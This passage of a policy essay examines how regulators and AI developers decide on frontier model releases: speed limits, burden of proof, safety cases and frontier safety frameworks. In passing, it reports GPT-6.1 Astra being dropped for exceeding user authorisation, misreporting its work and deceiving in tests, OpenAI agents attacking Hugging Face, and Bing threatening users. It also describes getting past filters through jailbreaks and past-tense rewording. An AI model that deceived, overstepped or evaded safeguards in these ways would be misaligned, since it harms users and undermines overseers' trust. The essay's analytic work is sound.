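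The drawback of a quota is that it also stops a developer who has good private evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no schedule of charges can reliably separate such a developer from a weakly optimistic one under worst-case learning. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change, not merely because the developer sounds confident. A developer with good evidence of safety therefore benefits from a competent regulator, since an agency that cannot assess the evidence has no grounds for raising the quota.

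### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A hard quota limits the level of technology, but some evidence arrives only with time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit that allows for learning from time as well as from use. Time and use can interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years.

The regulator first works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own evidence. It makes that path the upper limit at each date and revises the limit as evidence comes in. The developer may expand more slowly without paying anything, but never faster. There is no entry fee because, in this model, the regulator cares about the technology's effects and gives no weight to revenue.

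Whatever the developer knows, society does at least as well on average under the rule as it would under the regulator's direct control. A developer that knows no more than the regulator will expand as fast as the rule allows, and society then does as well as if the regulator had been in control. A developer that knows more may hold back to keep the option of avoiding some harm later. Society also gains from this caution, because it would suffer more from that harm than the developer would.

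Other rules offer the same guarantee, for instance by adding rewards for a developer that moves up towards the limit. But partway through, the regulator would do better to cancel the rewards, because that would make the developer more willing to stop on bad news. If developers expect the rules to change, they may speed up or hold back to influence the next ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the plain adjustable limit is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. This is a practical advantage, since governments find it hard to bind their successors.

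Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the same kind of rule remains best when people can use a delay to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

### Where the models differ from the AI industry

Regulators can count a model's users and estimate the computing power that went into it, but neither is a good measure of how dangerous the model is. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on puzzle games with different software around it. That improvement would not have counted toward a limit on computing power, and a limit on the number of users does not cover a company's internal use of a model.

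All three models assume a single developer, which matters most for the claim that a developer will stop when it finds bad news. If a monopolist stops, work on the technology stops too. A company with several close competitors may expect them to continue whatever it does, so stopping would lose it customers and prevent little harm. It might therefore continue despite evidence that would have made a monopolist stop. Separate quotas for each company would not limit the total unless the regulator divided one overall quota among them.

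The models also assume perfect enforcement, with a penalty so large that no developer would ever exceed the limit. This requires a regulator that notices violations in time and is willing to act. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape the rules in their own interest. A national limit also does not bind developers abroad. If one of them reaches the prohibited level anyway, the country with the limit has delayed the benefits without avoiding the harm.

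The worst-case guarantees do not protect against mistakes in the regulator's estimate of the danger. A regulator that greatly overestimates the danger will set a limit that is far too tight. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

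### Amodei's waiting period

The nearest practical proposal is a federal law that Anthropic's chief executive outlined on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and conditions on further advances. Amodei opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

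The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with little or no human involvement. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* says a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build a more capable successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that the wait is meant to give people time to study the model first.

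Anthropic has started a shorter version of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models, though safety work is exempt. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer. Anthropic also made a one-off decision to postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

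The proposal has some of the features that Koh and Sanguanmoo's results support. It sets a limit that does not depend on the company's stated beliefs, and it lets an agency change that limit. The exemption for safety work lets people learn about the model during the wait, which is useful only if they can do so.

But the theory doesn't support 60 or 90 days in particular, and it supports a different kind of limit, on how far the technology advances in a given time. A waiting period limits how often a new model can start work on its successor. If every generation had to wait 90 days, a chain of models that each helped to build the next could have at most about four generations a year. The maximum is about six with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14 days. None of these waits restricts how much more capable each generation is than the last. An adjustable limit should also loosen when the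 evidence is reassuring, so an agency that could only extend the wait would have half the power it has in the theory.

Anthropic's trial is harder to interpret. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, a developer that voluntarily slows down reveals that society would also want it to slow down. That inference holds only if danger is the developer's sole reason for slowing down. Gupta notes that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only weeks earlier, rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have had several reasons for buying, but the company's caution did not obviously hurt it. Anthropic also chose how long to wait, which in the theory is the regulator's decision.

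### Too weak, too friendly to large firms, or too costly abroad

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The arithmetic above supports him on the waiting period, since four large steps a year could be much faster than current progress. Amodei's fifth element, which would make further advances conditional on safety standards, is the part that could limit the size of the steps.

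Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so regulators who approve models one at a time would end up approving dangerous ones. An adaptive speed limit has a similar problem because it is only as good as the evidence used to adjust it. The objection applies less to a fixed wait, since no model has to pass a test, but the wait achieves little if 90 days of study cannot detect the danger. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, banning superintelligent AI permanently and pausing advanced development until federal rules are in place.

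The opposite complaint is that the rules would protect the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that only firms with many lawyers could comply, and that these firms would write the rules and keep others out. He also points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. The first point applies better to audits and risk assessments than to the wait, which needs few lawyers and would not affect a start-up whose models are well behind the frontier. The wait could even help competitors if it applies only to the leading company.

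Who writes the law is a more serious concern. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who likes much of the essay, says Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026 that contained none of these measures. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says he will make the five elements a priority. Bullock predicts Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, and suggests testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

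Enforcement would be difficult even with a good law, because a regulator would have to check how a company uses a model internally. Research on how to train a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more capable, so a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work, and somebody would need to see the work itself to check. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October 2026, which might make such checks possible at that company.

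The objection about foreign rivals is the hardest to answer. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so losing a full 90 days in each generation would use up the lead in two to four generations. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers can continue with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, a 90-day wait sets the company back by 15 days; if it would have made research three times as fast, by 60 days.

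The wait therefore sacrifices little progress while AI adds little to the speed of research, and the most when self-improvement is fastest. That is also when Amodei most wants a way to slow development, and when an American company would be hurt most by slowing down alone. In the first essay, he proposed seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Without that coordination, Congress would have to decide how much of the lead to give up for the extra time.

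## Who should have to prove what, and to what standard?

Under any limit on releases, whether a cap on trial users or a 90-day wait, somebody eventually has to judge evidence that may not settle the question. The burden of proof is the rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It matters little when tests give clear answers, but when results are as uncertain as those of the biology trial, it determines whether the public gets the model.

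Existing proposals and policies place the burden of proof differently. The industry draft bill that Anthropic supported would make the government prove danger, since officials could block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Some companies' own policies put the burden on the company by requiring stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

### One inconclusive test under three rules

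Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model and first tests whether it helps novices with a laboratory task that is part of making a virus. In this invented example, nine of the 60 novices who use only the internet complete the task (15%). Eleven of the 60 who use the internet and an older model that anyone can already download complete it (18%), as do 12 of the 60 who use the internet and the new model (20%). The regulator will tolerate an increase of up to 10 percentage points in the completion rate.

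The new model raised the success rate by 5 points compared with the internet alone (95% interval −9 to +19) and by about 2 points compared with the older model (−12 to +16). Both intervals include zero as well as increases that the regulator would not accept.

| Rule | What the evidence has to show | Decision after this test |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless harm is shown | An increase of more than 10 points over the internet alone | Release |
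| Release only if safety is shown | An increase of less than 10 points over the internet alone | Withhold |
| Release if marginal risk is shown to be small | An increase of less than 10 points over the older model | Withhold |

A low estimate from a small trial does not show that the risk is low. Many people who argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do, would still release this model because the best estimate is only 2 points. A regulator can use marginal risk to decide what to compare the new model with, but has to decide separately which side loses if the comparison is inconclusive.

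The rules also differ in how much evidence they give developers reason to collect. If the success rates stayed the same in a larger trial, about 170 people per group would be enough to show that the new model raises the success rate by less than 10 percentage points compared with the older one. Showing the same compared with the internet alone would take about 440 per group. A developer who may release unless somebody shows harm has no reason to pay for either trial, and could almost guarantee permission by testing only ten people. A developer who must show safety has a reason to run the larger trial, and also has the model and usually the money. But under that rule some harmless models will stay unreleased, because a small company or a university cannot afford a trial with almost 900 participants.

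### How sure is sure enough?

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The 95% interval is a research convention that doesn't account for what is at stake in a release. In the earlier invented example, an irreversible release did 100 units of good if the model was safe and 600 units of harm if it was dangerous. Releasing that model is better than never releasing it only if the probability that it is safe is above about 86% (600 ÷ 700). If the possible harm were 10,000 units, the probability would have to be above 99%.

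For a hosted model that the developer withdraws after a tenth of the harm has occurred, the figure is 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5%, so releasing it can be reasonable even if it is more likely dangerous than safe. All these figures compare releasing with never releasing. If the developer can wait for a good test, the standard for releasing now should be higher. A regulator that applied one standard to every release would be too strict with hosted models or too lenient with open weights.

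### Marginal risk compared with what?

A marginal-risk analysis begins with the defences that already exist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of email filters, which catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. The analyst then looks for harms that existing defences do not stop, such as intimate images of real people made with altered models, and asks how easily somebody could build new defences. The analyst can compare the release with the world as it is or with a more restricted release. An analyst who compares open weights with an API has to consider that people also get round the safeguards on APIs.

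The idea has spread into policy. A US government report on open weights relied on it, and OpenAI made it one of the criteria for deciding which dangers to track. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prioritizes a capability only if its risk is "net new" as well as plausible, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

Marginal risk is harder to quantify. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm would occur without language models, using past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. A scenario in which people lose control of an AI system has no such baseline, because the harm could not happen without AI. All of the risk is then marginal, so comparing AI with older tools cannot make it look small.

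*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm an open-weight model will do later, because users can train away its protections.

### Small steps that add up

The most serious objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that it can justify any level of risk if developers get there gradually. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. If a regulator allows each release to raise the yearly risk of a serious attack by 10% over the level with the models already available, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and almost seven times after 20.

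*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of exponential growth. It criticizes most strongly developers who compare a new open-weight model with their own previous one, because they cannot withdraw published weights to lower the baseline again.

Medical regulators face a similar problem with software updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a manufacturer whose diagnostic software is judged by the share of ill patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update makes one measure slightly worse and improves the other by half as much. The manufacturer alternates which measure it improves, so every two updates leave both worse. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly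 worse than at the start. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version prevented this decline.

An AI regulator could similarly compare each release with both the latest models and a fixed reference, such as the models and tools available in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk.

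A regulator using only a fixed reference might withhold a model because the total risk is too high, but this prevents almost no harm if an equally capable model is already free to download. The regulator should also compare the new model with the latest ones to see whether withholding it would help. If the total risk is too high but the new release adds little to it, the regulator has to reduce the risk another way, for example by making sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers. Lowering the total risk would also make it easier to allow later releases.

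### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In politics, people usually discuss the burden of proof as a question of "evidence-based AI policy". California governor Gavin Newsom called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only for policies that involve a large government commitment.

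Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements and argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk:

- **Harms that are hard to measure.** Researchers can easily find openly prejudiced statements in a model's output, but subtler associations persist after a developer has trained those statements away.
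- **Harms without precedent.** The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.
- **Harms to people unlike the researchers.** Work on fairness concentrates on race and gender as Western countries discuss them, and pays less attention to caste or to India's 22 official languages.
- **Harms that companies keep to themselves.** Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023.

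Industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

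Tobacco is an imperfect comparison because the industry was disputing evidence that existed, whereas for many AI risks the evidence is missing. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

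Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's article for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. A note added in October 2024 says only that some authors have unlisted affiliations. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it doesn't justify postponing process rules, because governments learn what the risks are through documents and inspections.

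Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. A government would set up an institute to study AI risks, and developers would register their frontier models and document risk assessments, security, computing power, shutdown procedures and effects after release. Other goals include independent assessments, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious incidents, and a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. Without such duties, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because the documents may later turn up in a lawsuit. They quote published legal advice that warns engineers about this.

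The next table counts how many goals each government had reached in February 2025.

| | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6, and 1 proposed | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 2 proposed | 12 |
| Brazil | 3 proposed | 3 proposed | 9 |

The only goal that Canada, Britain and the United States had all reached was having an institute. No government had given courts the power to compare documents. The count predates California's SB 53, and it gives an institute without legal powers the same weight as compulsory incident reports. It roughly indicates which governments were asking for evidence, but not which were getting useful answers.

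### The case against acting early

Rules can also do damage when a government adopts them too soon. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies redesign their products around legal categories, which can move harm to places where nobody is looking, and that some of these changes cannot be reversed. The working paper contains no data, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

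If a limit on computing power proved badly chosen, companies that had organised their work around it would still have an interest in keeping it. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of risk, but they defend using it to trigger registration because a mistake there would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If a rule holds back a model that would have sped up the search for a drug, the patients who would have benefited will never know. This point is central to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's critique of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. A strict version of the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, because either could cause harm. A worst-case rule that considers every conceivable outcome has the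 same problem. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and many experts would describe the worst AI risks that way.

Casper and colleagues reply that process rules cost much less than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of what the 15 goals require. This is a good answer for those three companies but a weaker one for a small developer that would have to start a compliance department, so it matters that the goals apply mostly to frontier models.

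The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Leading supporters of evidence-based policy now recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. These recommendations all overlap with the 15 goals. The same supporters also cite tobacco and fossil fuels as industries where companies misused uncertainty. Some of the AI industry has also moved towards supporting regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to supporting mandatory national safety rules and asks for "meaningful action over policy perfection".

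The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules, specifically whether a government may restrict a release while the evidence is still coming in. The answer varies by model because, as with the standard of proof, it depends largely on how large the harm could be and whether the developer can undo the release.

### Who brings evidence to American regulators?

If the government has to prove harm, someone has to supply it with evidence. US agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and must consider them before deciding. Some people fear that companies get their way in this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match, which scholars call information capture.

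Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing attachments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and supplementary material. A language model extracted the citations. On comments the researchers had marked by hand, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, and 80% to 82% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the sources by type and compared commenters after allowing for the length of their comments.

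A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table shows the rate at which other groups cited sources, with businesses set at 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

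Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that firms leave the formal argument to their associations.

About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between the groups. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight of them, from universities, civil society, businesses and trade associations, made 55% of these self-citations.

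Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. They add that businesses cite few sources, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

The study's data do not fully support its description of businesses as advocates for a fixed position. A comment can contain original test results without citing anything, and the business category covers every kind of firm, most of which do not build frontier models. The study also could not measure whether any citation changed a rule, and it did not cover lobbying or private meetings.

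Universities and civil society groups supply much of the documented research, but they cannot see a developer's internal tests. If a regulator had the burden of proving harm from this research, it would rely mainly on people without access to the model.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a developer wants to offer a model through an API with a filter for dangerous questions.

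1. **Claim.** Offering the model in this way will not give a novice enough help to make a dangerous virus.
2. **Argument.** A novice would need answers to about 20 dangerous questions. The filter blocks 98% of them, so 20 answers would take about 1,000 attempts, of which 980 would fail. The company closes an account after three blocked questions, so the novice would need about 330 accounts, and the company would notice somebody opening that many.
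3. **Evidence.** Testers sent 5,000 dangerous questions and the filter blocked 4,900. In an exercise, staff opened accounts under false names, and the company's monitoring team noticed after 40.
4. **Search for defeaters.** A defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even though the evidence is accurate. A reviewer rewords the questions in the past tense, and the filter now blocks only 70%. Twenty answers then take about 67 attempts and 16 accounts, well below the 40 at which the company noticed.

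The case fails, and the developer must improve the filter, check customers' identities or withhold the model. A reviewer given only a list of test scores would probably have missed the problem, because 98% looks impressive by itself. With the argument, the reviewer can see how much depends on that figure and knows to check it.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, holds that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that these can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour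 emerges at each level of capability.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the procedure requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety case, assess the risk independently, and write an objection report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem invalidates the case.

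The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, and that these requirements slow its releases.

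The standard criticism of safety cases is that the people writing them can start from the conclusion they want and collect whatever supports it. This happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the design flaws that the case should have revealed. A long record without accidents had similarly misled the engineers of the Challenger.

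An AI developer faces the same temptation, and a launch date and competitors add to it. OpenAI's objection report is a sensible precaution, but the person who writes it and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the measures would be enough even if OpenAI fully implemented them, but thought they would be far better than current practice. Feakins and colleagues find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed so far.

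On 30 November, OpenAI proposed extending the burden of proof to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

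InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. Unless someone outside the company can see the evidence and reject the developer's case, the developer decides for itself whether it has met its burden of proof.

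## How do companies turn uncertain test results into a release decision?

Most leading developers have written down in advance how they will make release decisions. Their published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, tie these decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stated safeguards are required. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers have used them as a foundation for regulation.

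### The steps of a framework

Companies' frameworks differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same procedure. The example below shows how it works for the concern that amateurs could use a model to make biological weapons.

1. **Name a harm.** The company picks something severe enough to plan for, such as an amateur releasing a dangerous virus.
2. **Set a capability threshold.** The company describes what a model would have to be able to do before the harm became much more likely. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) puts the threshold at the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
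3. **Choose cheap warning tests.** A laboratory trial with novices takes months, and new models come out faster than that. Staff therefore rely on quicker tests, such as written virology problems, which a model should begin to pass before it reaches the threshold.
4. **Leave a margin.** The company draws its warning line some way below the threshold.
5. **Tie safeguards to the result.** A model that reaches the line needs stronger filters and better protection against theft before release. Some frameworks have also promised a pause if the safeguards are not ready.
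6. **Say who decides.** At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, a separate trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

### How wide should the margin be?

A margin has to allow for the test understating what the model can do today. It also has to allow for the model becoming more capable before the next test, because the company trains it further or users find better ways to work with it.

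Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80. The test can be wrong by 6 points in either direction, a model can gain up to 2 points a month after the test, and the company tests every three months. The company should set its warning line at 68, which leaves 6 points for error and 6 for progress. A model that scores 70 might really be at 76 and could pass 80 before the next test, while one that scores 66 would reach at most 78. If the company tested only every six months, it would have to lower the line to 62 and would flag more harmless models.

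It is hard to know how wrong the test can be. Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the error that arises when testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. GPT-6 Astra's score on a benchmark of puzzle games rose 37 points when ARC Prize changed the software around the model, which is about three times the margin in this example.

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. If it triggers a few weeks of extra study and a filter, wrongly flagging a harmless model imposes only a modest burden. But if an alarm means halting the project, staff have a strong reason to argue for a narrower margin or a different reading of the score.

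### When nobody can rule out the danger

Some results fall between the warning line and the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy in 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI has made several decisions on the same principle.

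The rule makes sense when the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the harm. The invented model from earlier would do 600 units of harm if it was dangerous. If safeguards prevent all of that harm, and their drawbacks in extra computing and wrongly blocked requests amount to 5 units, they are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 0.8%. If they prevent only half of the harm, the threshold is 1.7%. But shelving the model is better than an irreversible release only when the probability is above about 14%. So a company that cannot rule out a danger usually has enough reason to add a filter, but may not have enough to shelve the model.

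Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a small controlled trial that was part of the evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. One group used only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

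According to *Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, the internet group scored 25% (±13 points) and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% (±13), or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable. Opus 4 was below that limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70 and kept the standard protections.

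These figures alone justified the caution. Depending on where the true averages fell within the stated ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Some outside testers had also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

ASL-3 added filters, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information, at first only about biological weapons. Making a weapon takes long, repeated help, so the filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get round a model's protections on many questions. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits would slow down a thief copying a large model and give the company more time to notice.

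Anthropic could act quickly because it had started preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether its next model would need them. It did so because its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved on some of the biology tests, though it was still far enough below the threshold. A developer without safeguards ready would have had to choose between delaying the release and convincing itself that the danger was lower.

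Soon afterwards, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned whether tests like these measure the real danger, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since novices with AI showed no clear advantage in laboratory work. But writing a plan and growing cells are different tasks, and that result came nine months after Anthropic had to decide.

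*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by TheZvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei says the filters wrongly block so many requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. These drawbacks raise how likely the danger must be for the filters to be worth having, though probably not by enough to change the decision if the alternative is a serious risk of an epidemic.

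### OpenAI's cases, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels of model capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. The table is based on OpenAI's own announcements.

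| Model | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, which browses and operates software (July 2025) | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Treated it as High in biology and released it with safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (February 2026) | No proof that it had reached High in cybersecurity | Treated it as High as a precaution, the first time for cybersecurity |
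| GPT-6 Astra (7 August 2026) | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls |
| GPT-6 Astra (1 September 2026) | Had reached Critical | Began a limited release two days later |

Neither these findings nor the one about Opus 4 permanently stopped a release. Astra was released after a delay to strengthen security and monitoring. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing working code to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI planned to gradually loosen the restrictions for vetted security specialists.

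Astra also shows how late a warning can come. The Critical level requires safeguards during development because a model that can attack computer networks could do harm from inside the company, or if someone steals it. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the company announced that it could not rule out this level. A margin that allowed for progress would have triggered the stronger controls before that work began.

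### Two decisions not to go ahead

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model planned for release in October. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that the model did not do well enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to avoid tasks.

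This decision differed from the earlier ones because OpenAI objected to the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is most dangerous when it works on its own.

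The model is also a poor product. Customers would have complained about the same faults that worried the safety staff, and they could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so commercial interest and caution partly coincided. The decision would be harder for a company if a model served its paying customers well but endangered other people. OpenAI gave no new release date. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, from 1 December, still lists the rollout as halted.

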